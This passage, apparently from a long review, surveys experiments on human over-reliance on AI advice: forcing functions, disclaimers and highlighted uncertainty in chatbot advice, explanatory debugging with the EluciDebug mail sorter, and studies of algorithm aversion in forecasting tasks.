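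Making users think first could also prevent anchoring, because someone who chooses an ingredient before seeing the AI's choice does not start from the AI's answer. Or it could make accepting the recommendation take more effort. A recommendation that appears automatically is the easiest answer to give, but it is less easy when the user has to click or wait for it.

The meal experiment cannot separate these reasons, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. On average, fewer than 50 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A better test would make everyone wait 30 seconds but show half of them the recommendation from the start. The wait should help both groups if it works by interrupting a shortcut, but only the group that waits without seeing the recommendation if it works by preventing an anchor.

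Preventing an anchor by having people answer first is not enough. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, answering first did not get people to learn from the AI's explanations. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), everyone answered LSAT questions alone before seeing a chatbot's advice. When that advice was wrong and differed from their answer, participants who received no further intervention switched to it 56% of the time.

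There is better evidence that the effort of using advice matters. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and three colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations as a forcing function, where the AI reveals only part of its solution and the user has to work out the rest. De Jong (2026) says in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. As in the meal experiment, need for cognition influenced how much participants benefited.

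This is consistent with people weighing effort against its likely reward. It also fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people think carefully about a message only if they are able to. Under either explanation, a forcing function may have the least effect on the questions people find hardest. That is harmless if the AI answers those questions better than people do, but dangerous if it also does poorly on them.

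AI Watchdog reports that people relied less on wrong answers when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, but that showing the complete solution worked better still. This may be because the complete solution makes errors easier to find. Withholding half of it may make users do more work while taking away what they need to check the answer.

### Disclaimers and uncertainty in chatbot advice

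Bo and colleagues compared three ways of changing a chatbot's advice. Each of 397 crowd workers answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong.

One group saw the ordinary answer and explanation. Another saw the same text with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red or pink highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group read advice that left the answer implicit, so they had to work out which LSAT option it supported or do the final step of the jar calculation.

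In the table's LSAT columns, reliance means switching to the AI's answer. In the jar columns, it means any move towards the AI's estimate, and advice counts as wrong if it was no closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. The percentages exclude cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

| Form of advice | Over-reliance, LSAT | Under-reliance, LSAT | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
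|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer added | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

Leaving the answer implicit clearly reduced over-reliance in both tasks, but it more than tripled under-reliance in the jar task. Many people apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth a small calculation, so they ignored it whether it was good or bad. People also took much longer, and in the jar task the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first answer nearly doubled. This is the clearest sign that a forcing function can work by making advice harder to accept, without helping people judge it.

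Highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance on the LSAT questions by 18 points but appeared to raise under-reliance by 14, although the rise was not statistically significant. If the same changes occurred on a yes/no task with a system that was right 80% of the time, accuracy would fall by 7.6 points. The highlighting is also easy to misread. A low probability means that the model could easily have chosen a different word, not that the claim is likely to be false. For example, a model might give "boot" and "shoe" similar probabilities but give a high probability to the wrong price.

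The disclaimer was the only change that improved the balance between accepting good and bad advice by a statistically significant amount, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. It took people hardly any extra time. But Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons with the ordinary advice, so about two would fall below the usual significance threshold by chance alone, and this one only just did (p = 0.04). Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may stop reading it within a week. Bo and colleagues themselves doubt that the effect of a fixed disclaimer would last.

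None of the three changes made people significantly more accurate. On the LSAT questions, participants overall were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. In the disclaimer group, however, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

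All three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. If that discourages people from using the system at all, the changes may replace over-reliance with algorithm aversion.

Interfaces can also show uncertainty as a number. Bansal's participants did well with confidence percentages, but every group that had the AI's help saw them, so the experiment cannot show how much the percentages helped. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence level to the explanation made no detectable difference. Showing confidence can help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. That was true in Bansal's experiment, where seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews were among the 25 items on which it was less confident.

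Doubt expressed in words, such as "I'm not sure", might be easier to notice than a percentage. De Jong cites Steyvers and Peters, who argue that people rely heavily on such phrases to judge certainty and that language models tend not to use them. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, would like interfaces to convey doubt in ways that resemble human social cues. But if a model adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, the phrase will be no more informative than a fixed disclaimer.

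### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical solution is to remove the recommendation. Instead of proposing "sandal", the shop's software could point out the shoe's height and fastening and show similar items from the catalogue. After the worker suggested a label herself, such as "sandal", the software could list the evidence for and against it.

This has some support from Gajos and Mamykina, who found that people learn from explanations shown without a recommendation. But the AI in their experiments was always right, so the experiments could not show whether people would notice bad evidence.

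Incorrect explanations may also do lasting damage. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 160-person experiment that paired correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. According to the paper, people picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations, and this impaired their work after the AI's help had ended. The usual measure of over-reliance would miss this harm because the advice people accepted was correct.

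An interface without recommendations can also leave people exposed to omission errors. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. If it had offered only evidence, it would have given facts about every ingredient except that one, and a user who looked only at the evidence on the screen would still have made a mistake.

Finally, the design eliminates most of the time savings from automation. Weighing evidence for every shoe may take a worker as much effort as labeling the photographs herself, which is especially hard to justify if the software would have been right 99% of the time. Withholding the recommendation makes more sense for a few difficult decisions than for 500 photographs an hour.

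### Friction and repeated use

Forcing can be expensive because it takes time. A 30-second wait before each label would raise the shop worker's time per photograph from seven seconds to 37. At $12 an hour, the wait alone would cost $10 per 100 photographs. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the wait lowers over-reliance by 16 percentage points, as forcing did for the choice of ingredient, she would accept 0.8 fewer wrong labels per 100. Each wrong label avoided would cost $12.50, not counting the cost of any correct labels she rejected.

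Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In Bansal's experiment, forcing people to think only about the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident would have covered seven of the eight errors with half the interruptions. But users might then take not being interrupted as a sign that the answer was safe, and become even less likely to catch the eighth error.

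The interruptions could also depend on the user. Communications of the ACM describes a system from the Harvard group that asks probing questions to estimate how much someone will rely on the AI, and intervenes more if necessary. De Jong points out that beginners may benefit when the system withholds its suggestion, but experts may find this tedious, and that a system that decides who needs help takes that decision away from the professional.

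People may also get used to the interruptions. De Jong compares forcing functions to security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically after seeing them many times. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar "alert fatigue" among physicians. A doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis before seeing the software's could start typing the first plausible one that comes to mind, and the records would still show that she had decided first.

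Researchers know little about how long the benefits last. De Jong wrote in June 2026 that researchers had mostly tested forcing functions within single sessions. The longer studies he discusses are about trust and reliance more generally. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, logistics experts came to trust a planning system even though they recognised its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert followed chess players who used AI feedback and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it. These findings make it plausible that habits formed over months matter more than the effects seen in a single session, but they do not show whether forcing functions can create good habits. De Jong worries that professionals who use them might instead come to reflect only when the software prompts them.

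If an interface makes users think first, employers may remove that step before its effects are known. Riva thinks professionals in medicine or law may accept the step because the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. De Jong is less optimistic about professionals, because many have productivity targets that leave little time to reflect, and their employers can buy a competing tool that gives the same advice without the delay.

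## Letting users correct the system: explanatory debugging

When a shop worker stops to think and changes the software's label from "sandal" to "boot", she fixes that label, but the software will probably make the same mistake with the next boot. Her change is an output modification, which alters one result without changing the system. A model correction is feedback that changes how the system makes later predictions, so a single correction could prevent many errors.

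Software that learns from its users often lets them correct it only by giving it more correctly labeled examples. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe an engineer, Alice, who wants email from her colleague Bob to go to a "sports" folder when it mentions hockey and to a "project" folder when it concerns their work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, the software may treat Bob's name as a sign that a message is about sports. She would need many more of his messages to undo that, and she may not have them.

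Kulesza and colleagues propose explanatory debugging, a design in which the system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by editing the explanation. Alice would see the words the system uses to choose each folder, and could add "hockey" or remove "Bob" without knowing how to program.

### Why anyone would read the explanation

The proposal depends on people reading explanations, which they often ignore. To address this, it draws on the attention investment model of Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge. His *First Steps in Programming* asks when people will bother to automate a task. Someone who has misspelled a name throughout a document can correct each instance by hand or set up a search-and-replace command. The command takes more concentration at the start and may save a lot later, but it may also miss some misspellings or change text that was right.

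On Blackwell's account, people compare the attention they would spend now with the attention they expect to save, allowing for the risk that the effort fails. They judge from experience, and investigating the options takes attention too, so some people never consider the command at all. Leaving out the risk of making things worse, a correction pays when

chance that it works × attention saved later > attention spent now.

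Suppose Alice needs three seconds to move each misfiled message. A correction that takes 30 seconds and has a 50% chance of working is worth making if success would spare her more than 20 moves. If she had to read the explanation in one window and find the right setting in another, the correction might take 60 seconds, and success would have to spare her more than 40 moves. This is the reason for making explanations actionable, so that the user can change the system where she reads about it.

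The calculation resembles the one for checking a recommendation, except that the reward is saved attention rather than avoided harm. An error that Alice never notices takes up none of her attention, so it gives her no reason to correct the system. The model explains why people might fix a system that annoys them, but it is much less useful for explaining what happens with errors they don't notice.

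Blackwell tested the model with a computer simulation of the spelling task, which is weak evidence about how people treat explanations. A study by Bunt and colleagues, cited in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), provides more direct support. In that study, people who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any explanation of it.

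### What a good explanation contains

Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be sound (everything in them is true of the system) and complete (they leave out nothing important). Describing a neural network as a short list of rules would be unsound, because it does not work that way. An explanation that lists only the ten most influential words would be incomplete if the system uses 10,000.

A sound and complete explanation can easily be too long to read, so the 2015 paper also warns against overwhelming people. One solution is to choose a model simple enough to explain in full, instead of simplifying the explanation of a complicated one.

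The evidence for these principles is thin. In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and asked them why the software had chosen each song. Only four or five people saw each version of the explanations. People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. Those given explanations that were sound but left a lot out scored among the lowest, perhaps because they concentrated on one complicated page and neglected the others. These limited results support completeness more clearly than soundness.

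Soundness seemed to affect trust, since the three lowest trust ratings came from people with the least sound explanations. But participants could not tell what was wrong with their explanations. Those given complete but oversimplified explanations rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness, when the reverse would have been correct. A user's feeling that an explanation is accurate is therefore a weak safeguard.

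### What a good correction does

Corrections should be reversible as well as actionable, because users can make a system worse. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked 74 people to categorise passages from interview-style transcripts with software that predicted the categories. Users could change a category and also tell the software which words or phrases should have decided it. They built four versions of the software and compared the accuracy each person achieved with the accuracy that the category changes alone would have produced.

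Only one version gave a clear benefit, an average improvement of 18%, though individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. That version displayed the software's confidence in each prediction and how often it used each category. Adding more detail about the software's logic removed the benefit, possibly because there was too much on the screen. With the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good.

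The confidence display also had an unintended effect. One participant said it settled the matter when they were undecided, and another complained, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." A user who feels this way leaves the wrong prediction in place, so the software never gets the correction. Automation bias can therefore weaken the process that is supposed to fix the system.

The system should also honour every correction. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier design that combined the weight a user gave to a word with its own. The result could be far from what the user had asked for, which frustrated people because the software appeared to disobey them. The 2011 mail sorter instead moved a word's weight close to where the user dragged its bar.

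Correcting the sorter was still hard. Twenty-two people worked in pairs, and the pairs averaged 29 difficulties in 40 minutes while filing about 16 messages. The most common difficulty was deciding which of roughly 6,000 words to change. Of the participants' requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice on how to fix the software, such as which word to adjust and by how much.

With so many words, changing one may not alter any prediction. The 2015 paper therefore recommends making even small effects visible. A user who sees the confidence in a wrong prediction drop from 80% to 70% knows that her change helped.

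Honouring every correction makes sense for Alice's email, because Alice decides what belongs in her folders. It is riskier where the right answer does not depend on the user. A pathologist who habitually overestimates the share of tumour cells could teach the software to do the same, and would then lose an independent second opinion.

### How EluciDebug sorts mail

EluciDebug, the prototype built for the 2015 study, looks like an ordinary email program and sorts messages into two topics. It uses a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a statistical method that counts words. For each topic, the classifier takes the share of training messages in that topic's folder and multiplies it by the probability of each word in the new message appearing in that topic, once for each time the word appears. It then assigns the message to the topic with the larger result.

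The probability of a word within a topic is

Pr(word | topic) = (s + n) ÷ (S + N).

n is the number of times the word appears in the topic's training messages, and N is the total for all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing value s, normally 1, acts like extra appearances of the word, and S is the sum of the smoothing values for all the words. Without smoothing, a word that never appeared in a topic's training messages would have a probability of zero for that topic. Since the classifier multiplies probabilities, that one word would rule out the topic whatever else the message contained.

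Smoothing also lets the user adjust the classifier. In an invented example, the classifier uses 10 words and has seen 100 word occurrences in each topic. The word "puck" has appeared three times in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. The user knows the word is a much stronger sign of hockey than those few messages suggest, so she drags its hockey bar up, which raises its smoothing value for hockey from 1 to 9.

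| Invented example | Probability of "puck" in hockey | Probability of "puck" in baseball | Odds in favour of hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.036 | (1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.009 | 4 to 1 |
| After the correction | (9 + 3) ÷ (18 + 100) = 0.102 | (1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.009 | about 11 to 1 |

Suppose a message contains "puck" and "coach", and that "coach" has appeared five times in baseball messages and never in hockey ones. With folders of equal size, the classifier gives the message a 60% chance of being about baseball before the correction and a 63% chance of being about hockey after it. Other messages that mention a puck also shift toward hockey. But if the baseball folder held twice as many messages and the word counts were unchanged, the odds of hockey would halve and the classifier would label this message as baseball again. This would baffle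 a user who didn't know that folder size affects the prediction as well as the words.

A fixed smoothing value of 9 would matter less as the user labelled more messages. If "puck" had appeared 30 times in hockey messages, the 9 would be less than a quarter of the total, compared with three quarters at the start. EluciDebug prevents this by raising the smoothing value in proportion to the word count, so the correction keeps its relative weight.

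The rest of the screen follows the principles fairly closely. One panel explains the selected prediction with a cloud of the message's words, where larger words favour their topic more strongly, and a bar chart of folder sizes. Another lists every word the classifier uses. EluciDebug keeps this list short by starting with the ten words that best separate the topics. Users can add or remove words, drag their bars, and undo as many changes as they like. Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has just changed.

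Users of the prototype can edit the list of words, but not the explanation of an individual prediction. If they spot a bad reason beside a message, they have to find the same word in another panel to change it. Making explanations actionable was meant to remove this kind of effort.

### The hockey and baseball experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, which they could correct only by labelling messages. The classifier began with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, from old internet discussion groups, and there were 1,185 more to sort. Participants had 30 minutes and were told to "make the computer's predictions as accurate as possible".

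The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages placed in a topic that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging to a topic that the classifier places there. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
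|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Message views | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with the words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words, using only the labels | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

By the end of the session, people with EluciDebug had a better classifier than the other group, although they had labelled about a quarter as many messages. On average, they also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Each of their actions improved the F1 score about twice as much as an action in the other group. But they took fewer actions in the same half hour, so their advantage was smaller per minute than per action.

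The fourth row of the table qualifies this success. During the session, the labelling group's classifier could use only ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, as text classifiers often do, the labelling group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The ten-word limit kept the explanations readable, so a system without explanations doesn't need it. For a designer who cares only about accurate sorting, and whose users will label 182 messages in half an hour, the version that uses every word and explains nothing looks like the better choice.

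The retrained classifiers used none of the EluciDebug group's changes to individual words, yet they scored 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 the group had achieved with its edited lists. It is therefore hard to say how much the editing contributed beyond making up for a short list of words. One result does favour editing. When the researchers compared the two groups after equal numbers of actions, the labelling group was never ahead, even with all the words included. The labelling group's higher score came from doing far more labelling.

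Editing words is most useful to someone in Alice's position, who knows what she wants but has few examples of it. It may also distract people from labelling messages when that would help more. Three people using EluciDebug labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

### What participants understood

After the session, participants took a test about a classifier that had learned from three short messages on swimming and tennis. They predicted how it would sort 12 new messages and explained why. The correct prediction for each message depended on an obvious word, a word with no natural link to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. The researcher marked only the explanations, because participants could have guessed the predictions, and did not know which version each participant had used.

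The two groups did about equally well on obvious words. On words with no natural link to the topic, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8, a gap that accounts for most of the 52% difference in total scores. Recognising these words matters because they are the accidental associations a user might want to remove. However, only the EluciDebug group could see a list of important words during the test, so some of the gap may come from looking words up rather than from what participants had learned in the previous half hour.

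Both groups did badly on the questions about folder size. The EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the other group 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance, and most people in each group got none right. The chart of folder sizes had been on the screen for the whole session, so the explanation was complete, but people understood only half of it. They may have had little reason to notice the chart, since the two folders started out equal.

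People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with a better one, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It also combines both groups, and the EluciDebug group scored higher on both measures, so the difference in tools could have produced the correlation even if understanding made no difference.

An earlier experiment varied people's understanding while keeping the tools the same. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people the same adjustable internet radio station for five days, and half of them first had an extra 15-minute lesson on how it chose songs. The lesson improved their understanding, and the improvement lasted all five days. Using the station did not detectably improve anyone's understanding, but people who didn't get the lesson still became more confident that they knew how it worked. Their average confidence rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25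 out of 7, about the same as the people who had taken it.

That rise is a reason to doubt that familiarity cures automation bias. The benefits of understanding were also modest. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. The lesson did not detectably increase people's satisfaction with the music.

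### Correcting a system and catching its errors

The 2015 experiment did not measure over-reliance. Participants never had to accept or reject a recommendation and face the consequences, so we don't know whether people using EluciDebug would have let fewer wrong predictions through. The instructions also made looking for errors their only task, whereas a shop worker has to get through the photographs and might never open the list of words.

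Participants removed an average of 7.4 of the ten words that EluciDebug started with, which suggests that they were evaluating the software's explanations and not just its answers. But some of the removed words may have been useful even though they looked irrelevant.

A better model can reduce the number of errors people accept even if they become less careful. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in every 100 predictions and its user accepts half of them. She corrects the model until it makes only 10 errors per 100, but she comes to trust it more and accepts eight of those 10. She now accepts eight errors instead of 10, although her over-reliance, the share of the model's errors she accepts, has risen from 50% to 80%. An evaluation of model correction therefore needs to report both the number of errors users accept and their rate of over-reliance.

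Kulesza and colleagues found no difference between the groups in perceived workload, which is encouraging for a tool that shows so much more on the screen. They also expect people to keep using it, but they infer this from the rapid improvement during the first ten actions and from earlier research in which people gave up on debugging tools that did not soon seem useful. A 30-minute session cannot show whether Alice would still be adjusting words in her third month, when the remaining errors are rare and each correction saves her less attention.

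They also suggest that explanations without any means of correction would frustrate people. Other researchers later tested this prediction. The 2015 experiment could not, because one group had both explanations and word editing and the other had neither. For the same reason, it cannot show which feature produced the better classifiers or the higher helpfulness ratings.

### Beyond word counts

Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes because it responds to a correction at once and people can follow its arithmetic. They left open which other models would suit the approach and how designers would have to change them. Their results come from a classifier that counts words and sorts messages into two topics, so they are weak evidence of how well people could correct a large language model.

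A language model has no single setting for how strongly "hockey" counts towards the sports folder. Alice could instead tell it in a sentence how to file Bob's messages, which would be easier than dragging bars. But a language model's written explanation may not describe the process that produced its answer. If it doesn't, the explanation is unsound in the 2015 paper's sense, and editing it might not fix the cause of the error.

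Alice would also find it harder to tell whether the model had applied her correction. Software could help by re-sorting a sample of her old messages and marking the ones that moved, much as EluciDebug does with its grey background. An experiment on such a design should include some corrections that the model does not apply, and record how often people notice.

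## Letting users modify the output: the forecasting experiments

People using EluciDebug changed the model that sorted their mail. In the best-known experiments on user control, run by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants could change individual forecasts but not the statistical model that produced them. The three researchers were studying the opposite problem to automation bias. They wanted to know why people refuse to use an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and how to change their minds.

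In this research, an algorithm is any fixed rule for turning data into a forecast, even a formula that weights a few test scores. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Yet many professionals ignore algorithms, and in a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used them to make clinical predictions.

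### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of five studies in the 2015 paper, 361 people in a university laboratory predicted how successful MBA students had been, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group first saw how accurate the model had been for 15 students. A second group made their own forecasts for 15 students and saw how accurate those were, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer earned $1.

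People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The same thing happened in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

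Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on them. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between the two groups. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for this reluctance to rely on a model after seeing it err.

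Part of the reaction may have been reasonable. The instructions described the model as sophisticated, but its forecasts of MBA success missed by an average of about 23 percentiles, so people who saw only its results had good reason to think less of it. This does not justify the reaction of people who saw that their own forecasts were even worse. In three of the four experiments that could test this, people who had seen the model outperform them were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results.

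### People who prefer the algorithm

Other researchers found that people favoured algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. They measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two, which is called the weight of advice. When 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, the average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and her co-authors also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and these researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

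The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. None of Logg's participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to a human forecaster or split about evenly between the two.

Most of Logg's experiments also compared an algorithm with another adviser, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants had to give up their own judgement to use the model. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task with 403 people, who saw no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

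People who "appreciate" an algorithm in Logg's sense, preferring its advice to other people's, may still give it too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 earlier participants, so adopting it outright would have been most accurate. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.34. They gave advice from a single person a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best.

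Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who relied on the advice more. That comparison covers only three events, including whether a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, so a few unexpected outcomes could have changed the result.

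### Choosing a model that one can change

If people avoid algorithms because they cannot tolerate errors they are unable to fix, letting them change the output might make them more willing to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018). Participants forecast how real American high school students had scored on a standardised mathematics test, as a percentile from 1 to 100. They had nine pieces of information about each student and could also use a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students. Participants were told that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

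The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, who were paid $10 for an hour of experiments plus a bonus of up to $5. They earned the full bonus if their 20 forecasts were within five percentiles on average, and lost $1 for each additional five percentiles of error. Before starting, most participants had to choose between using the model and using their own forecasts for all 20 students. One group could use the model only without changing its forecasts. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 with any number. A fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they wanted, without having to choose beforehand.

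The second study used the same task with 816 people recruited online, who earned $1 and a bonus of up to 50 cents. It varied how far people could move each forecast.

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Online | None | 47% |
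| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

Letting people change the model's forecast by up to two percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points. Raising the limit to ten percentiles had no detectable effect. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast, rather than as much as possible. With only about 200 people in each online group, they could easily have missed a difference of several points between the two limits, but any such difference would be small compared with the gap between no control and a little.

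People adjusted the forecasts by less, on average, than they were allowed to. Online participants who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was ten, 2.61 when it was five and 1.33 when it was two. Someone who wants to move a forecast by five percentiles should move it by the full two when that is the limit, but many did not.

A two-percentile change is also far too small to correct a typical error of 17.5 percentiles, so people cannot have chosen the model for the practical ability to fix its mistakes. They may have valued influencing the result. The wording of the choice may have contributed too. For people who could make no changes, choosing the model meant agreeing to "use only" its estimates. The adjustable option was to use the estimates and change them "if need be", which sounds like giving up less control.

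A supplementary experiment raises the question of whether the reluctance has much to do with algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either the model or another person, and told them in both cases that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles, and others could not change them.

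| Source of the forecasts | Chose it when they could not change it | Chose it when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 21% | 41% |
| Statistical model | 46% | 69% |

Being able to adjust the forecasts made people more willing to use them, by about as much when they came from a person as when they came from the model. People therefore seem reluctant to let any source they know to be imperfect decide for them, and more willing if they keep some say. They were also more than twice as likely to accept a forecast they couldn't change from the model as from a person with the same record, which agrees with Logg's findings. "Algorithm aversion" is a slightly misleading name for this pattern, since people were even more averse to relying on another person.

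### After a first round of forecasts

In the first two studies, people chose whether to use the model before they had tried it or seen how well they did with it. The third study, with 818 online participants, had them try it first. Nobody could opt out of the model for the first ten forecasts. Half the participants had to use its estimates unchanged, a quarter could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

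Participants then rated their satisfaction with the method they had used, before learning their average error and earnings. Next, they chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could use the model's forecasts unchanged, use only their own, or adjust the model's forecasts. Some people could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles, while others had no limit.

People who could modify the forecasts were clearly more satisfied than people who could not, and those allowed only limited changes were no less satisfied than those allowed unlimited ones. People who could modify the forecasts were also slightly more confident that the method had performed well, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence about satisfaction with the method than about confidence in it.

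At the end of the study, people who had been able to make changes in the first round also had a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who had used the model unchanged thought their own errors were smaller than the model's, while people who had been able to modify it thought the errors were about equal. The model was more accurate than the participants, so having some control moved their opinions closer to the truth.

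Most surprisingly, 30% of the people who had been able to modify the forecasts in the first round chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them unchanged. Being able to modify the forecasts seems to have made some people willing to accept them as they were.

The 18-point gap may have other explanations. People who had used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on their own errors. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to their preference for their own judgement. Nearly three quarters of these participants, however, chose the adjustable version, which they had not yet tried, compared with just over half of the people who had already used one. Some of the gap may therefore reflect curiosity or a desire for control they had not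 yet been given. Across the groups, only 11% to 19% of people chose to rely on themselves alone after learning that their forecasts had been wrong, and the rest still used the model in some form.

The earlier draft also reported that people who could modify forecasts were more tolerant of errors. Those who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident once they learned how they had done, while the others hardly reacted. The accepted version withdraws this interpretation because participants saw two alternative methods, along with feedback on their own method, when they gave the later ratings. The drop could therefore have come from learning that they might have had more control. The published abstract no longer lists tolerance of errors among the benefits.

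### Why the forecasts became more accurate

In both of the first two studies, people who could modify the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not. The first round of the third study suggests that this was not because they found and corrected the model's mistakes. Everyone in that round had to use the model, so the researchers could see how people's changes affected the forecasts. People who used the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than people who could change its forecasts freely. The errors of people who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles fell in between, and were not detectably larger than the unchanged model's.

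The benefit came from more people choosing to use the model. The table shows how people performed in the second round with the method they chose.

| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentiles | Average distance from the model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, changes of up to 10 | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 | 0 |
| Model, free changes | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 | 14.72 |

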